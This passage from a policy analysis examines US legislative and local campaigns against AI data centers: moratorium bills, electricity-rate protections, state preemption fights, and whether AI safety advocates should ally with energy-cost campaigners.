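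Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026, and Maine's came within one House vote of passing. In August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered a pause in connecting data centers to the grid and an audit of proposed projects.

### Two bills in Congress

The most ambitious federal proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt construction until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and several other matters. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version in June. In February 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (GRID Act), which mostly concerns electricity rates.

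| | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Hawley and Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers covered | Those that develop or run AI models at scale, and others above 20 megawatts with high-power or liquid-cooled equipment | Those of 20 megawatts or more, except some that serve federal agencies |
| New data centers | No construction until Congress meets the conditions | Allowed if they take no power from the grid |
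| Existing data centers | May run but not upgrade | Must leave the grid within 10 years, and until then need a yearly certificate that they do not raise rates |
| Electricity bills | Later data centers must not raise them | Owners can offset any increase by paying credits |
| AI products | The government must approve them as safe before release | Nothing |
| Workers | Policies to prevent job losses from AI, a share of the wealth for the public, and union jobs at data centers | Union agreements for building the power plants |
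| Local consent | Communities can approve or reject a project | Nothing |
| Environment | Data centers must not harm it or worsen climate change | Power plants must obey existing laws |
| Subsidies | None for data centers | Owners must disclose those connected with utility service |
| Exports | No computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws | Nothing |
| Enforcement | Inspections and subpoenas by the Energy Department | Fines of at least $1 million a day |

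Sanders's bill lists its safety demand first, and its findings quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". The halt would end only when Congress had met every condition and expressly lifted it. This protects the safety demand on paper, because a law on electricity bills alone would not end the halt. But Congress could later amend or repeal the law and lift the halt in exchange for lower bills.

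Under the bill, companies could also keep training new systems in the data centers they already have, although the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The required review would apply to products "before those products are released", so a system that a company used only internally might not be reviewed. The bill also leaves the creation of the reviewing agency to the later laws.

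Neither bill is likely to pass. Ocasio-Cortez's version had nine co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Most lawmakers in both parties reject a moratorium. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with a Trump cabinet member that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag" to China.

The GRID Act has support from both parties but is unlikely to pass, according to Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences*. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, said the bill effectively bans new grid-connected data centers, which would stop utilities from shifting costs to the public. An energy investor doubted that it was constitutional, because states regulate utilities. If Watten and colleagues are right about the past, the bill could also cost households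 money, since data centers that leave the grid stop helping to pay for it.

Hawley has often warned about the dangers of AI, yet the rate bill does not mention them. In E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers*, he explained the bill by describing voters as saying, "We do not want to pay more in energy." Hawley and Blumenthal had put their safety proposals in a separate 2025 bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. Separating the bills keeps the safety proposals intact, but Congress can pass the rate bill and ignore the safety bill.

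### Price protections and company pledges

States have made more progress on rates than Congress has. Oregon passed a law requiring utilities to charge data centers a different rate from other industries, and Missouri's 2025 law on utility charges requires separate rates for very large customers. Delaware paused new connections above 25 megawatts while it wrote a special tariff (a published set of prices and terms) that would make data centers pay their full cost to the grid. Ohio was preparing one too, and at least six other states were pursuing similar measures by June 2026, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

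A special tariff works best for equipment that serves only the data center, but regulators may struggle to prove that a particular power plant or line benefits only one customer. Tariffs also do little about wholesale prices, which caused two-thirds of the increase in the Texas model. In January 2026 the Trump administration and 13 governors from both parties tried to address wholesale prices by pressing PJM to have technology companies bid on 15-year contracts to finance new power plants. PJM agreed to connect data centers faster if they brought their own generation, and said those that didn't might lose power first in a shortage.

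In March, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed a White House pledge to build or buy new power for their data centers and to pay for grid upgrades. Trump said the companies needed "PR help" because people expected data centers to raise electricity prices. Daly called the promises voluntary, and Sanders said voters needed more than that. The pledge did little to address the concerns of AI safety advocates, since paying for a power plant does not restrict what the companies do with the electricity. The need for more electricity also helps explain why states have been lifting their bans on reactors.

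### The 2026 elections

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centers in November 2026, and only one town voted in favor of data centers, according to reports quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters raised concerns about energy bills and land use. These campaigns did far better than California's Proposition 15 campaign against reactors did in 1976, but the comparison makes them look stronger than they were. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, and a town that refuses a new data center does not have to replace anything it was using, as California might have had to if Proposition 15 had passed.

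Democrats who had campaigned on restraining data centers won congressional and governor's races, according to Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026). It's hard to say how much the issue helped them, because the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections. In September, Data Center Watch had reported limited evidence that positions on data centers consistently decided elections.

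Races for utility commissions are a better test, because commissioners set electricity rates. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on Georgia's commission, where Republicans had long held every seat. Daly names rising power prices as a key factor in Democratic wins that year in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey. A commissioner elected on this issue can make data centers pay more, or refuse to let a utility build for them. But such a commissioner, like the state commissions that reviewed the cost of reactors, has no authority over the technology's safety.

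### What the campaigns have won

| Kind of result | Examples | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026 | The developer can try again or go elsewhere |
| Moratoria | New York's order and the local pauses | Usually until officials finish a study or write rules |
| Price protections in law | Oregon's and Missouri's separate rates | Until legislators change them |
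| Company pledges | The White House pledge of March 2026 | As long as the companies choose to keep them |
| Limits on what AI systems may do | None | |

Oregon's and Missouri's rate laws are safeguards in the sense used for the nuclear cases, although both are too new to have withstood much pressure. Canceling data centers might limit AI indirectly by leaving companies with less computing power, but opponents would have to stop far more projects than they have so far. Construction is still growing, and a company refused in one county can build in another.

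In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, published by the Brookings Institution, Turner Lee and West (2026) argue that companies still need to be held accountable despite the rise of moratoria. Sanders's bill would address this by keeping its halt in place until Congress created the oversight. Local pauses are more modest, but they give officials time to write rules on matters a county can regulate, such as zoning and noise. All of the state and local pauses described here can end without a rule about AI systems. New York's study covers the grid, water, air quality and host communities, and permits can resume once the state finishes it, even if no one has examined what the computers will be used for.

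## What AI safety advocates gain and lose by joining energy-cost campaigns

AI safety advocates disagree about whether to join the campaigns against data centers. Supporters of an alliance think a large, angry public could give AI safety the political influence it lacks. Opponents expect the campaigns to settle for cheaper electricity, or to push data centers into another county, while companies keep building more capable systems.

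### Where AI safety groups stand

The best-known AI safety groups built their campaigns around AI systems rather than data centers. PauseAI wants an international pause on developing the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute organized a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. ControlAI lobbies legislators for similar limits, and Encode co-sponsored a 2025 California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. These demands don't depend on what happens to electricity bills.

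Sanders's moratorium bill brought the two causes closer. In February 2026, a month before introducing it, Sanders met Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, MIRI's leaders had for decades treated persuading the public as a distraction. Soares now speaks at protests, including one that March outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI's American branch, also spoke. But that protest was about the race between AI companies, and Soares and Yudkowsky did not endorse Sanders's bill just by meeting him.

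In Transformer's article, the people who openly favored a broad alliance were organizers and communicators. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, calls jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centers "symptoms" of a small group of investors and executives having too much power. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". He wants them to seek out people concerned about data centers.

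Some opponents of data centers have moved toward the safety advocates' position. In *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, Schlosberg and Jones (2026) asked political leaders to rein in the technology itself. They write for Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns against data centers. In the same week, Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) introduced a proposed Limits to AI Act, intended to restrict AI as well as data centers. A coalition can therefore spread the demand for safety as well as dilute it, though neither proposal has become law.

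Andy Masley and Anton Leicht have argued in detail against an alliance. Masley belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and worries about advanced AI. He has spent a year and a half correcting claims about data centers' use of water and energy. He thinks the backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety, but says he is unsure. Leicht went further in *Press Play To Continue*, arguing that even someone who cares only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause, including Sanders's version.

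The disagreement also appears on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that the bill wastes political capital that advocates should use to pursue an international treaty against superintelligence. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* proposes slipping safety clauses into local bans, although its author does not consider a moratorium good policy either.

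### Numbers, allies and letters to Congress

The campaign against data centers is much larger than the AI safety movement. The San Francisco protest drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) reports that the Stop Data Centers Coalition has more than 500 member organizations from 47 states, and that Seattle residents sent their city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium. It also describes farmers in Oregon who drove tractors to city hall, and a beauty salon worker in Maryland who quit her job and led a successful campaign for a moratorium. County officials are likely to know people like these, and AI safety groups have few such members.

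The industry's money makes such allies more valuable. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy argues that safety advocates cannot win by persuasion against that much money unless they join larger constituencies. Congress will write AI laws whether or not they do, and the organized groups that take part will shape those laws.

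Opposition to data centers also crosses party lines. Leicht thinks this helps less than it seems to, because proposals that unite the populist left and right, such as a cap on credit card interest, have rarely passed. Moderates distrust both sides. When Sanders introduced his bill, moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the whole idea instead of offering a milder version. Leicht wrote this before the November elections, in which voters approved restrictions in almost every local ballot measure on data centers, so moderates may now be more cautious about dismissing the issue.

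An alliance has already helped defend state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into a budget bill. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, led more than 140 organizations in a letter against it, according to Truthout's *Dangerous Giveaway to Big Tech CEOs Included in GOP's Draft Budget Bill*. Tech Oversight's *Plot to Thwart State A.I. Laws Draws Condemnation From All Corners* (2025) collected other objections. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican governors had also objected, so the letter's signers deserve only part of the credit.

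A coalition letter on preemption published by Friends of the Earth cites data centers' pollution, water use and effect on the cost of living. Leicht agrees that the coalition against preemption worked, but thinks this was because stopping a bill is easier than writing one. Groups that want entirely different AI laws can still agree that Congress should not override state laws. Similarly, at Shoreham, people who feared an accident and people who worried about their electricity bills could both want the plant closed.

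### What the allies might accept

Congress could answer the cost argument without addressing AI safety. In September 2026 the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3, as Portuondo and Davidson (2026) reported in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*. The bill would require state regulators to consider making new data centers of 100 megawatts or more pay the full cost of the equipment built to serve them, including equipment left unused if a company cancels.

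The regulators could still say no. They would have a year to begin a proceeding and two years to decide, and the bill exempts utilities in states that have already held one (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Many of the states with the most data centers probably have. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterms (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

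Three days before the House vote, Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that AI companies had a responsibility to make their systems safe, and he opposed a moratorium. That same week, he was ready to legislate on electricity costs. The House bill had never contained a safety demand, so it did not dilute one, but it shows how easily legislators can separate the two issues. As Saunders points out, a household can see its stake in a utility bill without taking a position on superintelligence.

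Masley worries that a moratorium could crowd out better laws. Voters may see the candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher than the one who wants to regulate AI models. Once a politician has backed a ban, the next AI bill may look unnecessary. He says he doesn't know whether this will happen. Hawley and Blumenthal's separate bills on electricity rates and AI testing suggest that legislators can take up both issues, although neither bill has passed.

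Companies could weaken the alliance by paying for their own power, but that would not end it. Rogers and colleagues report that 53 percent of Americans told Gallup in 2026 that they opposed a nuclear plant in their area, well below the share who opposed a data center. Opponents of data centers most often cited environmental reasons or a lack of community consent, and those objections would remain even if companies paid a fair price for electricity.

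Leicht expects the safety advocates to lose the argument over its details even if a national pause passes. Groups worried about jobs or the environment have larger constituencies, and legislators would want a victory before the next presidential primaries. Congress might then halt construction but leave out the controls on chip exports, or restrict public products but not what companies develop internally. Sanders's bill already has the second gap.

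### The cost of disputed claims

Masley also objects on grounds of honesty. Many people believe that each question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water, which he says is wrong. He also describes a widely read story about a data center and dry taps that concerned the building's construction, not the water it used in operation. Safety advocates already ask people to accept something that sounds like science fiction. If they repeat false claims about water, people have a good reason to doubt their other claims.

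Claims about electricity bills are risky in the same way. There is strong evidence that data centers raised prices in recent PJM capacity auctions, but weak evidence that they raised prices nationally before 2025. If a safety group promised voters that a moratorium would lower their bills and turned out to be wrong, its opponents would bring that up the next time it described a dangerous test result. The Union of Concerned Scientists had influence in the 1970s largely because its evidence was good.

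Masley argues that environmental campaigns can also strengthen the belief that AI is useless. People find it hard to believe that a chatbot is both an absurd waste of electricity and dangerously capable. Someone who refuses to try current systems will have less reason to worry about future ones.

These are objections to repeating bad claims, not to working with the people who believe them. Masley says he knows of no AI safety group that uses the false water figures, and he sees the campaigns as a chance to talk to people who haven't thought much about AI risk. But critics can attribute an ally's claims to a group that never made them. The LessWrong critique of Sanders's bill predicts that the industry will present all AI regulation as "left-wing populist environmentalism dressed up in safety language", no matter how carefully Sanders talks about extinction.

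### Whether fewer data centers mean less dangerous AI

Refusing a data center reduces the computing power available to AI companies only if they do not build it elsewhere. A project that met opposition in Memphis moved across the state line, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, which uses the case to argue for a national halt. Masley adds that companies train the most capable systems at perhaps a dozen large campuses, and he knows of no campaign that has blocked one of them. Most other data centers run existing systems for customers. Blocking those makes AI slower and more expensive for the public but does not stop training.

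Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked centers elsewhere. Multiplying by 50 states gives 10 to 21 days, but this is crude because Virginia matters far more than Vermont and a national shortage might have effects that separate state shortages would not. The LessWrong critique's guess is that a year-long national freeze might delay the most capable systems by some months. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that state bans would delay AI progress very little and a national ban somewhat more.

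How much time a freeze buys depends on where progress comes from. Suppose companies triple their computing power every year, and better algorithms triple what they get from each chip. Together these give a ninefold gain a year. If a freeze stops the growth in computing power, algorithms alone need two years to produce the same gain. Now suppose that algorithms improve sixfold a year and computing power only doubles, for a twelvefold gain. Under a freeze, that gain takes

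log 12 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.4 years.

The freeze costs the companies a full year in the first case and less than five months in the second.

Recent evidence points toward the second case. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. A freeze on construction would leave the companies' researchers and existing machines in place. But the second calculation assumes that researchers would go on improving algorithms just as fast without more computers. They probably would not, since they test new ideas on the same machines, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A national freeze would therefore slow progress by more than that calculation suggests.

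Algorithmic progress causes trouble for safety laws too. California's 2025 law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic used fewer to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. A legislature that wants to limit dangerous systems may have to define them by what they can do, which is much harder to measure than electricity or chips.

A national moratorium could also move construction abroad. Leicht thinks computing power, money and skilled staff would gather in another country, perhaps one where American voters and courts have no influence. He doubts that the export limits in Sanders's bill would prevent this, because supply chains would migrate over time and other countries could pool the machines they already have. He thinks only an international treaty would work, and that Congress would pass the domestic ban long before anyone had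 negotiated one. Masley is less hostile to a national moratorium with strict export controls, the one outcome he thinks might make the backlash worthwhile for AI safety.

Safety advocates also have a reason to prefer a few very large data centers, which governments can find easily because they use so much power and give off so much heat. If local opposition pushed companies toward many smaller sites, inspectors would find it harder to know who was training what.

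### Whether states can regulate AI safety

States can regulate the safety of AI, a power they never had over reactors, because Congress has not reserved AI safety for the federal government. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a comparable law that December. Companies can still challenge such laws in court, for example as a burden on interstate commerce.

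Federal preemption would change this. The main proposals differ in what they would leave to the states.

| Proposal | What it would take from the states | What it would leave them | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget provision, May 2025 | Laws regulating AI, for ten years | Laws that treat AI like any other technology | Removed by the Senate |
| President Trump's executive order, December 2025 | Laws that conflict with a national AI policy, if Congress agrees | Rules on data centers, child safety and the state's own use of AI | The order tells officials to sue states and draft a bill |
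| Draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Probably laws on how people and businesses use AI | Not enacted |

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. EPIC is right that a president cannot cancel a state law by order. An agency could override one only with authority from Congress, which has not given any agency that power over AI in general.

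The states could therefore lose in Congress. The June draft, from a California Republican and a Massachusetts Democrat, would pre-empt state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). People who fear a catastrophe care most about regulating development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) considers a federal standard possible.

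If Congress bars states from regulating AI development but lets them regulate electricity and land use, they will have roughly the powers they had over reactors. A state could refuse a data center because of its effect on electricity bills, but not because of what the company was training there. Judges might then ask, as they did in Vermont, whether an electricity law was really about safety. If legislators had publicly called a data center ban a defense against superintelligence, their statements would be evidence that it was.

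This gives advocates a reason to push for state safety laws now, and to label them as safety laws rather than hide them in energy bills. Congress could still override those laws, but it would then have to decide openly what should replace them. Advocates also have a reason to oppose preemption even if they have no interest in data centers. Preemption limited to three years would be much less damaging than the Atomic Energy Act's, which has no end date, although three years is a long time in AI.

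### Where the nuclear comparison holds

The nuclear cases show how states treat utilities, but they are a poor guide to whether blocking a data center makes anyone safer. A reactor mainly endangers the people around it, so residents who disliked the site and activists who feared a meltdown wanted the same thing. An AI system can do harm far from the data center where it was trained, so if the developer moves to the next county, residents get what they wanted but the risk that worries activists is no lower.

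States also have less leverage over AI companies than they had over utilities. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) defends a moratorium as the only leverage the public has for winning democratic control of AI. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) replies that moratoria will not bring about democratic control. New York's leverage worked at Shoreham because the state set the price of nearly everything LILCO sold, and the company could not move its business off Long Island. Google does not need a rate increase from any state, and several states are usually willing to supply the electricity it does need. A national halt would give Congress leverage like New York's over LILCO, at least until companies could build abroad.

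Delay will probably harm data centers less than it harmed reactors, because demand for computing power is still rising. If investment in AI fell sharply, many delayed projects would probably be canceled, and local campaigns would look more effective than they had been.

Safety campaigners in 1979 could also press an existing regulator, the NRC, which issued its emergency-planning rule 17 months after Three Mile Island. No federal agency licenses AI systems, so after a serious AI accident Congress would first have to create or empower one, unless states had already set up their own offices.

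The comparison holds up better on how long restrictions last. Dutch residents and climate activists spent 2021 and 2022 fighting a 200-megawatt data center that Meta planned near the town of Zeewolde, and the company gave up after the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land it needed. The government now confines data centers above 70 megawatts to two sites. In Ireland the grid operator, not parliament, stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts. That pause lapsed in December 2025, and Rogers and colleagues note that campaigners had no political win to defend. Data centers now use 23 percent of Irish electricity. Two cases prove little, but they resemble the American record on reactor bans, where laws that required a vote held up better than laws that waited for an official finding.

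### Experiments on what moves people

Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 people to test which of 11 arguments about AI's harms made them most willing to act. Rogers, who works there, and two colleagues report that arguments about the environment had the largest effect. Job losses, which people mention most often when unprompted, ranked much lower, and extinction ranked last. Anger was more closely linked to action than fear or anxiety was.

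The result supports McCoy and Sherman's view that talking about extinction alone will not fill a town hall. It is weaker evidence about electricity bills, which are not among the arguments Rogers and colleagues describe. If each person saw one argument, about 300 people saw each, which is enough to separate strong arguments from weak ones but not to rank similar ones reliably. The link with anger is a correlation, because researchers can't assign people an emotion as cleanly as they can assign them a text. The three people who wrote the summary also support the campaigns, and one runs a fund that pays for them.

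An argument that works in one study may fail in the next. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues repeated experiments on three well-known ways of presenting climate change with 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that any of them was persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies together on 13,544 Americans. AI risk messages have had far less testing.

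Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US*, asked Americans to compare climate policy packages with randomly varied contents. Adding affordable housing, a higher minimum wage or a job guarantee increased support. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine AI safety with lower bills. But participants had to judge each package as a whole, while legislators can split one up, as the House did when it voted on electricity costs alone.

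None of these experiments can show whether a law will last, because they measure what people say shortly after reading something, usually without an opposing argument. Missouri's 1976 ban on charges for unfinished plants did not face a serious test for decades. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a climate law that its supporters presented as relief from high prices, was tested sooner. After the other party won the next election, Congress ended many of the law's clean-energy tax credits early. Presenting the law as economic relief may have helped to pass it, but did not protect the credits for long.

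### A data center agreement with a safety reviewer

A dispute over rates at Diablo Canyon produced a safety committee, so advocates might try the same bargain over a data center. Suppose an AI company wants 500 megawatts for a new training campus, and the utility must spend $800 million on lines and substations to serve it.

| | Diablo Canyon, 1988 | Hypothetical data center agreement |
|---|---|---|
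| What the company wanted | To charge customers for a $5.5 billion plant | 500 megawatts of power |
| Price clause | PG&E earned money mainly for electricity it produced | The company pays for the equipment for 15 years, whether or not it uses the power |
| Reviewers | Three experts, from candidates PG&E helped to nominate | Three experts, with no company role in choosing them |
| Who pays the reviewers | Electricity customers | The company |
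| What they review | The plant | The company's most capable systems, wherever it trains them |
| What they can do | See records, visit, publish advice and get a reply | The same, with a fixed penalty if the company withholds records |

If the utility earns an 8 percent return, the company pays about $93 million a year. If it leaves after five years, about $627 million is still unpaid, so the agreement requires the company to post security for that amount. Without that requirement, a utility with a million households would have to collect about $93 a year from each for another ten years. A $3 million budget for reviewers would add only about 3 percent to the company's payments for equipment, so money would not be the main obstacle.

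The legal objections are more serious. A utility commission has power over rates and service, and a judge might ask what the safety of an AI model has to do with either. Diablo Canyon's committee at least reviewed the plant whose cost was in dispute. A county that attached the clause to a building permit would face a different problem, because the U.S. Supreme Court requires such demands to be related to a project's effects and roughly proportionate to them. A demand about noise or traffic would meet that test more easily than one about a catastrophe elsewhere. The legally safest route would be a state law that authorizes the reviewers directly.

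A voluntary contract would avoid some of these problems but not preemption. If Congress gave federal regulators sole authority over AI development, the company could argue that the state had forced it to accept the clause. Entergy's promise to Vermont's utility regulator did not protect the legislature's acts from preemption.

The terms would depend mostly on whether the company could leave. PG&E had already built its reactors, but an AI company negotiating before construction could go to another state. A state with spare power would still have leverage, because grid connections are scarce and the next state may have a long queue. It would have to use that leverage before signing, since the company would have little reason to accept new terms afterwards.

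The reviewers might also see very little. The company that owns a data center is often not the one training models there, and it cannot hand over a tenant's test results. A developer can also train part of a system at one site and finish it at another. The agreement therefore ties the reviewers to the developer and not to the building, but doing so makes the clause harder to justify as a condition of electricity service. Few people could do the reviews, and many of them would have worked for AI companies. The San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace raised the same concern about Diablo Canyon's committee.

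*Why not take the AI fight to the ground* makes a simpler proposal, that a county banning data centers also forbid AI companies to supply "untested models" there. It predicts that companies would fight the clause, and the aim is for the publicity to make people ask what an untested model is. A court might well strike down the clause, and could strike down the whole ban if it were badly drafted. The paper also concedes that most voters might never notice the clause. In that case few people would defend it later, as happened with Wisconsin's restriction on reactors.

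Residents may be the hardest party to satisfy. They would have to accept the data center in return for a fair price and a committee of experts, and they might reject the committee, as Diablo Canyon's opponents did.
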